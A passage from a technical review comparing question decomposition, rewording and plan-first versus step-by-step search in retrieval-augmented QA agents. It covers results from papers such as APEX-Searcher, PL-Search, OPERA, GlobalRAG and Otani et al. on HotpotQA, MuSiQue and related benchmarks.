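MRR is also an odd measure for multi-hop questions because it counts only the first correct passage. A system that found Monet's birth date at rank 1 and never found Pissarro's would get a perfect score. Mean average precision, which also counts the other correct passages in the top ten, rose from 0.217 to 0.238 with sub-questions alone and to 0.322 with both parts.

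Qwen wrote five sub-questions for 98.6% of the HotpotQA questions, although about two-thirds of those questions need only two pieces of evidence. Three extra steps would seriously harm a chain, where each step depends on the one before, but in this pipeline they only add passages for the reranker to sort. However, the system writes all the sub-questions at once and never answers them, so it can't use the name of a bridge entity in a later query. Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, which may explain why sub-questions alone added only one point of F1.

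Ammann and colleagues list cases in which splitting can make things worse. If the original question is already specific, sub-questions can add noise or draw the search away from what the user wanted. Occasionally, none of the sub-questions retrieves better evidence than the original question. A reranker that doesn't suit the subject matter can also reduce or remove the benefit.

Splitting also slowed retrieval. A single search took 0.03 seconds per question, adding reranking raised that to 0.88 seconds, and the full pipeline took 18.9 seconds, mostly because a 32-billion-parameter model had to write the sub-questions. Storing the sub-questions would avoid this delay only when someone asked the same question again.

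### What does a question lose when a system splits it?

An older experiment found no clear benefit from decomposition, even under conditions that favored it. In *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a dense retriever to search twice. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's. The first query is the whole question, and the second adds the first retrieved passage to it, so the retriever never writes a sub-question.

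The researchers compared it with human sub-questions on 100 bridge questions from HotpotQA. One question asks for the address of the public house whose landlord is Mick Carter, and its first sub-question asks which public house that is. In the second sub-question, they filled in the correct name, The Queen Victoria, whether or not the first search had found it. The table shows recall, the share of the needed evidence that was among the top passages.

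| Queries | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question, then whole question plus first passage | 54.9% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| First sub-question, then second | 50.0% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Whole question, then second sub-question | 51.0% | 64.7% | 68.6% |

With 100 questions, gaps of one to five points could easily be due to chance. The last two rows are almost the same, so the first sub-question worked no better as a query than the original question.

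The researchers suggest that splitting a question removes clues, because words in one half can help with the other. They give examples in which only the split version failed.

| Original question | Sub-question that failed | What the retriever found | Missing clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the album with the Notorious B.I.G. song "Unbelievable" released? | When was the album *Ready to Die* released? | An album of the same name by the Stooges | The rapper's name |
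| What is the birthday of the author of *She Walks These Hills*? | What is the birthday of Sharyn McCrumb? | Tané McClure, a singer and actress | That she is an author, and her book |
| Whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped end the death penalty in Australia? | What is the stage play that helped end the death penalty in Australia? | An article about capital punishment in Australia | That the play is about somebody's death |

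The first mistake would be hard to notice because two albums are called *Ready to Die*. The Stooges released theirs in 2013 and the Notorious B.I.G. released his in 1994, so a system that read the wrong passage correctly would still report a real release date for an album with the right title.

The two methods used different retrievers, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting is useless. The sub-questions went to a single-hop retriever, while the whole questions went to one trained for two-hop searches. On HotpotQA as a whole, a single-hop retriever given only the original question had a recall of 25.2% in the top two results and 52.1% in the top 20. Those figures cover a different set of questions, but they suggest that good sub-questions and a correct bridge entity helped the single-hop retriever perform almost as well as the two-hop one.

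The type of retriever also matters. Wolfson and colleagues had found that decomposition improved retrieval, but their retriever only matched words. With such a retriever, every word about one hop interferes with the search for the other, whereas a trained encoder can learn which parts of a long question matter for each search.

### Can a system put the missing context back?

A system can keep the sub-questions and add context to each one. Zhong, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Retrieve*, do this with ReDI, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B they trained on 3,403 complex queries from a commercial search engine. ReDI splits a query into sub-questions and writes an interpretation of each. For a retriever that matches words, the interpretation adds synonyms and related terms. For a dense retriever, it describes in ordinary prose what the searcher wants to know. An interpretation of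 "Who was the father of Cleopatra IV?" might mention the Ptolemaic dynasty and the kings of Egypt. The system then searches for each sub-question separately and adds up each document's scores, so a document relevant to several of them ranks higher.

The researchers tested ReDI on BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 difficult queries, many of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Finding a relevant document for these queries takes some reasoning, though most are not chains like the Antiochus question. The scores in the table are nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 100. BM25 is a standard word-matching method, and SBERT is a small dense retriever.

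| Query | BM25 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| One long, expanded query | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| Sub-questions | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Sub-questions with interpretations | 30.8 | 22.8 |

Sub-questions alone beat the original question with both retrievers, but with BM25 they did worse than a single query with extra reasoning added. Adding interpretations to the sub-questions gave the best result with both retrievers. Joining the sub-questions and interpretations into one long query worked about as well as searching for them separately with BM25, so most of the gain with BM25 must come from the added words. With SBERT, joining them did much worse. A dense retriever like SBERT represents the whole query as one point, so a long query that mixes topics can end up close to none of them.

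ReDI's lead over the best long queries is less certain than its lead over bare sub-questions. The researchers tuned a BM25 setting that limits how much a repeated query word counts, and used the value that worked best on BRIGHT. ReDI scored between 28.1 and 30.8 across the values they tried, while a long query written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 29.2 without that tuning.

Zhong and colleagues also compared letting the model choose how many sub-questions to write with fixing the number in advance.

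| Sub-questions | BM25 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.7 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 27.7 | 20.6 |
| 15 | 27.0 | 19.4 |
| Model chooses | 30.8 | 22.8 |

Letting the model choose the number of sub-questions makes sense, because a simple question needs fewer searches than one with many parts. But the benefit is surprisingly large. Going from three sub-questions to fifteen changed the BM25 score by no more than about a point, while letting the model choose raised it three points above the score for the best fixed number. Some of that gain could come from better sub-questions, if a model writes worse ones when it has to produce a number it wouldn't have chosen.

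Splitting lost its advantage with a stronger retriever, ReasonIR-8B, a dense model trained on long queries that contain reasoning. ReDI scored 30.7 with it, while two methods that write a single long query scored 31.8 and 32.2. The researchers think that ReasonIR already does something like decomposition internally and that splitting the query disrupts it. This fits the 2020 result, in which a retriever trained on two-hop questions did as well without sub-questions.

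Interpretations can also mislead the search, because the model writes them before it sees any evidence. If ReDI's interpretation of the question about Cleopatra IV's father mentioned Ptolemy IX, the search would favour passages about her brother.

### Is splitting better than rewording?

If much of the benefit comes from better wording, rephrasing the question might work as well as splitting it. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, tested this with MultiSearch, a search agent built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each step it sends three queries at once, then summarizes the useful results. They trained three versions that could only rephrase the question, only add related terms (concept expansion), or only split it. A fourth could use all three methods, and a fifth had to send several queries but got no guidance on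 writing them.

The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on three single-hop benchmarks and four multi-hop ones (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle).

| How the agent wrote its queries | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 48.1 | 30.1 | 37.8 |
| Splitting only | 48.9 | 31.0 | 38.7 |
| Concept expansion only | 48.7 | 32.5 | 39.4 |
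| Rephrasing only | 48.9 | 32.8 | 39.7 |
| All three | 51.0 | 34.7 | 41.6 |

Splitting did worse than rephrasing and concept expansion, and it fell behind on the multi-hop questions, where it should have helped most. Part of the gap comes from Bamboogle, which is a very small benchmark. Without it, splitting and concept expansion tie at 30.7% on the multi-hop benchmarks, and rephrasing leads with 31.7%. Splitting did best of the three on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many comparison questions.

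The agent's design may explain the result. Even the rephrase-only version could search again after reading its results, so it could follow a chain one hop at a time. Splitting within a single step helps such an agent less than it helps a system that searches only once. It also produces queries for the second hop before the agent knows the bridge entity.

Splitting a comparison question into separate queries within a step can determine whether a model answers it correctly. Liu and colleagues show a run in which Search-R1 was asked whether Portland International Airport and Gerald R. Ford International Airport are both in Oregon. Search-R1 sends one query at a time, so it searched for the whole question, received a passage about Portland's airport and answered yes. MultiSearch sent a separate query for each airport and found that Gerald R. Ford is in Michigan. The researchers chose this case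 as an illustration, but the failure is easy to understand, because passages about one airport can fill a short list of results.

### What did splitting cost with a 2026 model?

In May 2026, Theodore Cochran registered a plan to compare two ways of answering questions about 24 research papers. One was a RAG system that searched once, and the other was an agent that browsed a wiki compiled from the papers. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) also reports a follow-up test, outside the registered plan, of a RAG system that splits the question before searching. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers in all three systems.

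In the follow-up, Claude split each of 13 questions once, into two to five sub-questions that made sense on their own. The program ran the full RAG system on each sub-question and kept only the passages cited in the answers. Claude then answered the original question from the combined passages. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results.

| Measure | Searching once | Splitting first |
|---|---|---|
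| Tokens for all 13 questions | 78,000 | 491,000 |
| Time for all 13 questions | 3.3 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
| Connecting findings across papers (out of 10) | 3.25 | 9.50 |
| Organisation of the answer (out of 10) | 7.88 | 9.38 |
| Cited claims that the cited passage supported | 53.8% | 32.4% |
| Average length of an answer | 385 words | 604 words |

Splitting the question made the answers much better at connecting findings from different papers, but used 6.3 times as many tokens as searching once. The two scores out of 10 come from the four questions that most required connecting papers. The wiki agent scored 9.88 on this measure but used 3.4 times as many tokens as splitting. The system that searched once was a stronger baseline than a plain single search because it sent several versions of each query and used a reranker.

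The test used only four questions, and it doesn't show that splitting itself caused the gain. Splitting gave Claude more passages to read, and the answers were longer, with more room to mention connections. A fair test would let the other system read as many passages and write answers as long.

When multi-hop questions were split, the share of cited claims that GPT-5.4 judged to be supported fell from 76.0% to 39.1%, the opposite of what Cochran had predicted. On simple lookups it rose from 36.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.4 was a rather poor judge, though. It agreed with two human annotators on only 69 and 65 of 100 claims from the other two systems, and was usually stricter when they disagreed. The annotators didn't check any claims from the system that split questions, so the true size of the drop is unknown. Readers who rely on the citations still have reason to check them more carefully after a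 split, even though the answers looked better.

Token use depends on the design. Cochran's program wrote a full answer to every sub-question but kept only the sources. Ammann and colleagues' pipeline never answers its sub-questions, so it needs just one extra call to the language model. Running the sub-questions in parallel would also have saved time.

### When is a sub-question a better query than the original?

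For a chain, the second sub-question is usually the useful one. In Zhao and colleagues' run, searching for the whole Antiochus question already found Cleopatra IV's name, so asking "Who was the mother of Antiochus X?" could hardly have done much better. The first sub-question likewise added nothing in Xiong and colleagues' test. "Who was the father of Cleopatra IV?" is a much better query than the original because it contains her name, but a system that writes all its queries at the start can't include that name.

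In a comparison, such as one between Monet and Pissarro, both sub-questions are good queries from the start, and results about one painter can't displace results about the other.

In both cases, the sub-question has to keep the details that identify its subject. "When was *Ready to Die* released?" is a worse query than the original question, but "When was the Notorious B.I.G.'s album *Ready to Die* released?" is probably a better one, and the extra words add almost no computation. A system can also send the original question along with the sub-questions, as Ammann and colleagues did, in case the split left out information.

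Sub-questions help most when the retriever matches words or is designed for simple questions, so a gain measured with BM25 may shrink or disappear with a retriever trained on long, complicated queries.

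## Does a plan made in advance beat searching one step at a time?

Small open models that write a plan before searching usually score a few points higher than similar models that search one step at a time. In most of these comparisons, though, the planning model also had another advantage, such as extra training or more searches. The experiment that came closest to changing only the plan used larger models, and neither method was consistently more accurate.

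An agent that searches one step at a time can already follow a chain of hops, so a plan helps only if it does something more, such as keeping the agent from drifting off the question or skipping a hop.

### Which step-by-step systems do planners have to beat?

Most of the comparisons use agents that learned through reinforcement learning to search without a written plan. Search-R1 gets a reward only for an exactly correct final answer (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). *StepSearch* (2025) also rewards individual searches. AutoRefine, from *Search and Refine During Think* (2025), summarises the useful evidence after each search. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for good queries to AutoRefine.

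| System | Summarises after each search? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | No | An exact match with the reference answer |
| StepSearch | No | Searches that bring in new information, with a penalty for redundant ones |
| AutoRefine | Yes | Word overlap with the reference answer, and summaries that contain the answer |
| IG-Search | Yes | The same as AutoRefine, plus queries whose results make the correct answer more probable |

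These differences matter because a planner that beats Search-R1 may have had a more informative reward as well as a plan. StepSearch writes no plan when it answers a question, but Liang and colleagues point out that it was trained on MuSiQue questions with sub-questions from GPT-4o. It may therefore have learned much of what a planner learns.

### What did APEX-Searcher gain from its plan?

Chen and colleagues tested APEX-Searcher, their plan-first system from March 2026, with and without each of its parts. They train its planner and executor separately because they can't tell from a wrong final answer which of the two caused the mistake, and a bad plan could be rewarded if the executor reached the right answer by luck.

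The planner learns through RL on 10,473 MuSiQue questions with annotated sub-questions. The program calculates its reward in three steps:

1. It measures how close in meaning each generated sub-question is to each annotated one.
2. It pairs them one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and keeps the pairs with a similarity above 0.8.
3. It computes an F1 score from the number of pairs it kept.

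If the planner writes G sub-questions, the annotator wrote A, and M pairs match, the reward is

R = 2M / (G + A)

Suppose an annotator split the Antiochus question into two sub-questions. A plan that matches both and adds nothing scores 1. A plan that matches both but adds a third line scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8. A plan that includes only one of the two hops scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. The formula ignores order, so a plan that listed "the father of #1" before the question of who the mother was would also score 1, even though the executor couldn't use it.

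The executor learns by supervised fine-tuning on 14,604 worked examples, which two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, generated by following plans. The table shows average exact match on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle for the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Plan | Executor | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 27.55 | 13.42 |
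| Untrained | Untrained | 30.39 | 12.63 |
| Trained | Untrained | 33.82 | 18.10 |
| None | Trained | 29.11 | 23.52 |
| Untrained | Trained | 33.55 | 24.19 |
| Trained | Trained | 37.64 | 33.45 |

Asking the untrained 7B model to plan raised its average by 2.8 points, but the same request lowered the 3B model's average by 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that an untrained planner makes poor decisions that the executor then carries forward.

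The 7B model's gain came almost entirely from one benchmark.

| Benchmark | No plan | Untrained plan | Trained plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.11 | 33.52 | 36.79 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.27 | 42.92 | 46.30 |
| MuSiQue | 8.61 | 11.50 | 12.99 |
| Bamboogle | 35.20 | 33.60 | 39.20 |

Excluding 2WikiMultiHopQA, the average score is slightly lower with the untrained plan than with no plan. The drop on Bamboogle is only two questions, but HotpotQA has thousands of questions, so the drop there is less likely to be chance. After training, the planner improved on the no-plan score on both datasets.

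For the 3B model, training the executor mattered more than planning. It raised the average by 10.1 points without any plan, while a trained plan with an untrained executor raised it by 4.7. The plan helped more once the executor was trained, adding another 9.9 points. A small model that can't search and read reliably gains little from a good plan. But the executor's training examples followed plans, so it may do unusually badly when it has to handle a whole question without one, which would exaggerate the plan's value.

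A plan also gives APEX-Searcher more chances to search, because each sub-question has its own search loop. In a separate test with the 3B model, accuracy generally rose as the limit on searches increased from one to five. Some of the apparent benefit of planning could therefore come from extra searching. Each score in the tables comes from a single run.

StepSearch scored higher than the full APEX-Searcher system on MuSiQue, with 22.6% against 16.4% at 7B and 17.4% against 13.6% at 3B. APEX-Searcher had the higher average over all four benchmarks at 7B, 37.6% against 34.5%, because it led by 54.0% to 36.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other three, StepSearch averaged 33.7% and APEX-Searcher 32.2%. StepSearch was trained only on MuSiQue, while APEX-Searcher's executor was also trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. The comparison therefore reflects familiarity with each benchmark as well as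 planning.

### Does a plan improve a good step-by-step agent?

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) adds a planning step to AutoRefine. The resulting system, PL-Search, first lists its sub-questions. For each one, it then reasons, searches and summarises the evidence.

One example in the PL-Search paper is the question of which club the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. An agent without a plan put both parts of the question into one query, found pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards, and answered with a player, Lionel Messi, instead of a club. PL-Search looked up the 2007 winner, Kaká, and then searched for his club in 2012, Real Madrid. The researchers picked this case to illustrate drift, so it doesn't show how often a plan prevents it.

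Most of PL-Search's reward is the F1 score of its final answer. If the answer shares no words with the reference, the model can still earn up to 0.1 for using the right format and up to 0.1 for following its plan. The plan reward is based on the word overlap between each planned sub-question and the model's written reasoning for that step, also scored with F1 and averaged over all steps. The model gets the full plan reward if the average is above 0.25, and a proportionally smaller reward if it is lower.

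For example, suppose the planned sub-question is "Who was the mother of Antiochus X?" and the model generates the thought "First I need to find the mother of Antiochus X". The two share five words, so F1 is 2 × 5 / (7 + 10), or 0.59, which is well above the threshold. If the thought is instead "Next I should read about the wars of the Seleucids", it shares only "the" and "of" with the sub-question, and F1 is 0.24. Because the threshold is low, the wording of a thought can vary freely as long as it is about the right sub-question.

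The threshold was essential. When the researchers removed it, more overlap always earned more reward, so Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to copy its plan word for word into its thinking instead of using it. Around step 90 of training, its reward score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1.

Qian and colleagues compared PL-Search with AutoRefine on 12 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. PL-Search had a higher average exact-match score across the four multi-hop benchmarks on every model, with a mean gain of 5.3 percentage points. AutoRefine failed to train properly on one model, Llama3.2-3B-Base, where it scored 15.1% against PL-Search's 33.7%. Without that model, the mean gain was 4.1 points.

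### How much of that gain came from the warm-up?

PL-Search had another advantage over AutoRefine because its models went through SFT before RL, and AutoRefine did not. Each PL-Search model learned from 4,500 successful runs by a seed model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Base that had already learned to summarise and plan.

Single-hop questions give a rough idea of how much this warm-up helped, because a plan should make little difference when one search is enough. With Llama3.2-3B-Base again excluded, single-hop scores rose by only 1.2 points on average. The three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models gained between 2.5 and 3.0 points, while the three Qwen2.5 base models gained nothing. For the instruction-tuned models, at least, the training seems to have improved something other than planning.

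Subtracting the 1.2 points from the 4.1 leaves about three points that may be due to the plan. Even that could be too high, since a warm-up on runs with several searches might help most with multi-hop questions. When choosing examples, the researchers favoured runs with more searches and more varied queries, so the model could have learned those habits too. A better test would warm up AutoRefine on similar runs without plans.

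The length of the plans probably doesn't explain the gain. Plans made up 3% of all the tokens in PL-Search's training runs, and 16% of the tokens the model wrote. However, these figures don't show whether PL-Search and AutoRefine searched equally often.

Removing only the reward for following the plan lowered the multi-hop average by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Base and 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The models trained without this reward still had the warm-up and could still write plans, so the drop measures the effect of rewarding plan-following, not the value of having a plan.

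### Why couldn't RL teach most models to plan?

Qian and colleagues used the warm-up because RL alone usually failed. They identified three conditions a model had to meet. Two of them concern its entropy, which measures how varied its output is. A model with very low entropy nearly always makes the same choice, so it rarely finds a better one for RL to reward. A model with very high entropy writes almost at random.

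| Condition | Model that failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enough variety at the start | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Entropy stayed near 0.06. The model wrote plans, then ignored them in its thinking |
| Stable training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Training went well for about 50 steps, then entropy rose past 2.5 and the model lost the required format |
| The ability to summarise evidence | Qwen2.5-3B-Base, when it learned to plan first | Its reward rose to 0.55, then fell to 0.10 |

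Qwen2.5-3B-Base succeeded when it learned to summarise before it learned to plan. Its entropy started at about 0.5 and fell smoothly. The researchers obtained their seed model this way. The three conditions are a reasonable explanation of a few training runs, but they would need to be tested on more models before anyone could use them to predict which ones will fail.

A warm-up put every model tested into a usable range. Using the 3B seed's runs as warm-up examples led to slightly better final scores and more stable training than using runs by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The researchers think that small models can't reliably imitate the larger model's style.

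With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, PL-Search beat AutoRefine, which does not plan, only after the warm-up. It scored 40.1% on the multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for AutoRefine. With RL but no warm-up, PL-Search reached 33.5% before its training collapsed.

### Can a step-by-step agent catch up without planning?

Liang and colleagues work at Kuaishou, as do Qian and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. IG-Search, from April 2026, used the same Wikipedia collection and retriever as PL-Search, and both trained on questions from HotpotQA and the single-hop benchmark Natural Questions. But IG-Search improved the queries of an agent that searches step by step, without a plan.

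Its reward compares the model's confidence in the correct answer after reading the search results with its confidence after reading random documents:

IG = log p(answer | search results) − average of log p(answer | random documents)

On the Antiochus question, a query that retrieves the name of Cleopatra IV's father should make the reference answer much more probable, if the passage and the reference agree. A vague query that retrieves general pages about the Seleucids would barely raise that probability. The reward applies to the words of the query, so the model can learn which searches were useful even when its final answer is wrong.

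With Qwen2.5-3B, IG-Search averaged 43.0% on seven benchmarks, three of them single-hop. PL-Search also averaged 43.0% with Qwen2.5-3B-Base, compared with 40.5% for AutoRefine. Rewarding better queries, as IG-Search does, therefore raised the average as much as PL-Search's plan and warm-up did. Combining the two methods might work even better, since planning improves the choice of sub-question and the query reward improves the wording of the search.

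### What happens when a trained system loses its planner?

*OPERA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) reports a far larger effect. Its system has a planner that writes the sub-questions, an answerer that decides whether the passages are sufficient and extracts an answer, and a rewriter that rewords failed queries. The planner and answerer are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the rewriter is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They are trained one after another with RL, so the answerer is trained on sub-questions from the already trained planner.

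The researchers removed parts of the system and tested what was left on MuSiQue.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full system | 39.7% |
| Without the rewriter | 34.5% |
| Without the planner | 17.1% |
| Without the planner and rewriter | 16.7% |
| All three parts, with prompts but no training | 21.2% |

Removing the planner lowered OPERA's score by 22.6 points. The trained system without a planner did worse than the untrained system with one, which suggests a problem with the test. The answerer had been trained on single sub-questions, each with its own passages and short answer, but without the planner it was given whole multi-hop questions. An answerer trained on whole questions would probably have done better. The result shows how heavily OPERA relies on its planner, but someone building a system without a planner would train it differently.

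The untrained version gives a better idea of what planning adds. The table compares it with IRCoT, which uses each sentence of reasoning as the next query. Both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their main model.

| Benchmark | IRCoT, step by step | Untrained OPERA, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.7% | 44.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| MuSiQue | 18.8% | 21.2% |

The plan-first system scored 1.2 points higher than IRCoT on average, but it also had a rewriter, which IRCoT doesn't. On MuSiQue, planning and rewriting together added 2.4 points before training, and training added another 18.5.

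The training method also affected performance on single-hop questions. On Natural Questions, untrained OPERA scored 23.1%. SFT lowered that to 19.5%, and the full RL method raised it to 36.6%. The researchers attribute the drop under SFT to the model splitting questions that didn't need it. A planner therefore has to learn when not to split a question, and imitating multi-hop examples didn't teach it that.

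### What if both systems search equally often?

Luo, Cheng and colleagues counted searches in their October 2025 paper, *GlobalRAG*. Their system writes a fixed plan with placeholders. During training, it receives rewards for plans that resemble a larger model's, for correct answers to sub-questions, and for an exactly correct final answer.

They also retrained Search-R1 on the same questions with the same RL algorithm, which removes two of the usual differences between systems. The table shows average exact match on WikiHop, an older multi-hop benchmark, and the four benchmarks that APEX-Searcher used.

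| Model | Search-R1 | GlobalRAG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23.5% | 27.3% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4% | 33.7% | 5.3 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.9% | 33.6% | 2.7 points |

GlobalRAG still ran about twice as many searches as Search-R1 on most of the benchmarks, so it had more chances to find the right passage.

StepSearch ran slightly more searches than GlobalRAG but had a lower average score with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 28.2% against 33.7%. GlobalRAG led by 11.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7.2 on Bamboogle (a difference of nine questions), 4.1 on WikiHop, 3.4 on HotpotQA and 1.5 on MuSiQue. The comparison doesn't control for training data, however, because GlobalRAG had trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA and StepSearch hadn't.

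That difference in training could account for much of the largest gap, GlobalRAG's 11.5-point lead over StepSearch on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The original Search-R1 scored 33.4% on that benchmark, and the version that Luo and colleagues retrained scored 42.4%, still without a plan. If StepSearch gained as much from the same training, GlobalRAG's lead would shrink to 2.5 points. On MuSiQue, which both systems had trained on, the lead was already small.

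StepSearch also scored 13.4% on MuSiQue in these tests, well below the 22.6% that *StepSearch* reports, so the document collection or some other part of the set-up must have differed. StepSearch's lead over APEX-Searcher on that benchmark might disappear if the same researchers tested both.

Luo and colleagues then removed GlobalRAG's rewards one at a time, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The average fell from 27.3% to 25.2% without the reward for resembling the larger model's plan in meaning, and to 26.0% without the reward for resembling its structure. It fell most, to 23.2%, without the reward for correct answers to sub-questions. That version still wrote plans and earned rewards for good ones, but it did no better than the retrained Search-R1. The gain appeared only when training also taught the model to answer its sub-questions.

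### What if only the plan changes?

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, avoided most of these problems by not training anything. Their two prompts were almost identical, except that one asked for the entire plan and the other for one action at a time. Both methods had the same tools, worked examples, and limit of 30 tool calls per question. The plan-first agent could rewrite its remaining steps only after a tool call failed. *D²Plan* (2026) also reports better results when a trained agent can revise its plan.

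The results, published in May 2026, cover four models, with three runs of each configuration. Each question in the multi-hop test combined up to five HotpotQA questions, and a language model graded the answers.

| Model | Plan first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 51.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.5% | 51.9% |

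Otani and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally accurate, which is fair for the study as a whole. On these questions, however, step-by-step search scored 9.8 points higher with Qwen3-235B and 3.2 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini. Both differences were statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for the structure of each question. Planning did better with the other two models, but its leads were smaller and not statistically significant.

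They also tested the models on four sets of questions about structured databases. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the methods scored within three points of each other. In the other three, planning raised Gemini-3-Flash's score by 3.8, 15.4 and 17.2 points. When a search failed, the step-by-step version of Gemini often repeated it exactly. On one of these benchmarks, it repeated at least one call in 29.3% of questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned first. Having to rewrite the rest of the plan may have led it to try something else.

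Neither method had an overall advantage on longer chains. Accuracy fell as the number of dependent steps rose, but in most cases it fell about as much for both. Otani and colleagues had expected a planner that could replan after a failure to do as well on these chains as step-by-step search, even though step-by-step search can react to each result.

Planning used fewer tokens on the HotpotQA questions. The step-by-step agents read 1.4 to 1.9 times as much input because they had to reread the instructions and history before every action. In the Antiochus example, however, the plan-first system made more model calls, so how much computation planning takes depends on the program around the model. *Only Ask What You Don't Know* (2026) found a similar pattern within a planning system, where hiding the results of a preliminary search from the planner hardly changed accuracy but raised the cost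 by 22%.

This experiment has weaknesses too. HotpotQA is a poor test of chaining, and recent models can answer many of its questions from memory. The search tool was itself an agent that read the passages and returned a short answer, so both methods had help with the hardest part of each hop. The experiment is still the best evidence on the effect of changing only the planning method.

A better plan might not have changed much. *SANA* (2026) gave agents an ideal plan for answering questions from very large collections of data. The plan helped less than ideal search or ideal data analysis did.

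### How much does the plan itself contribute?

For trained open models, the benefit seems to shrink as the model gets larger. The table groups PL-Search's results by model size and omits the model on which AutoRefine failed to train. The last column also omits Bamboogle, which is so small that chance can move an average by a point or more.

| Model size | Models | Mean multi-hop gain | Without Bamboogle |
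|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | 5 | 5.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 7 to 8 billion | 3 | 3.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 14 billion | 3 | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |

In APEX-Searcher, planning helped the untrained 7B model but hurt the untrained 3B one, the opposite of the pattern in trained models. A small model probably benefits more from a good plan but is less able to write one. Training improves its plans, so it then has more to gain from planning than the larger model.

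Planning in advance helps most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where PL-Search's mean gain for the same 11 models was 6.6 points, compared with 3.8 on MuSiQue, 3.7 on HotpotQA and 2.3 on Bamboogle. APEX-Searcher's largest gain was also on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even before training. Some of the benchmark's questions ask which of two films has the older director. A planner can write all four lookups in advance, whereas a step-by-step agent might omit the second film while it looks up the first. The benchmark's questions also come from templates, which makes them easier to split. Many HotpotQA questions need only one hop, so a plan has less to improve.

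Most of the improvement in planning systems comes from training. When APEX-Searcher's parts are added in order, planning without training raises the 7B model's score by 2.8 points, training the planner adds 3.4, and training the executor adds another 3.8. For the 3B model, the first step lowers the score by 0.8 points, and the next two raise it by 5.5 and 15.4. A different order would change each part's measured contribution, but the 3B model's 20-point improvement would still depend almost entirely on training.

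Planning in advance, with good training, probably adds about three points of exact match on multi-hop questions for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and more when the question has parallel branches. Better training in step-by-step search can produce a similar gain. To measure how much of the gain comes from the plan, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same successful runs, with the plans deleted from one copy's training data, and give both copies the same number of searches.

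## When should a system plan, and when should it change its plan?

Most planning systems handle every question the same way. APEX-Searcher and PL-Search, for example, carry out their plans as written, which adds a few points of accuracy for small trained models. A more flexible system could skip the plan when one search is enough, or change the plan when its searches fail, but it would have to recognise these situations in time.

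### How does D²Plan revise a plan?

Luo, Wu and Feng (2026), in *D²Plan*, divide the work between two models. A Reasoner writes the plan, the queries and the answers. A Purifier reads the passages from each search and passes on only the facts that help with the current sub-question. The system works as follows:

1. The Reasoner decides whether the question needs one hop or several. If it needs one, the Reasoner searches without a plan.
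2. Otherwise it writes an ordered list of sub-questions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet.
3. It searches for the answer to the next sub-question. If the Purifier finds nothing relevant, the Reasoner rewords the query and tries again, up to three times.
4. If a search succeeds, the Reasoner answers the sub-question and rewrites the next one so that it makes sense by itself.
5. If every attempt fails, the Reasoner rewrites all the remaining sub-questions, including the one it is stuck on. The training examples allow one such revision per question.
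6. When no sub-questions remain, it answers the original question.

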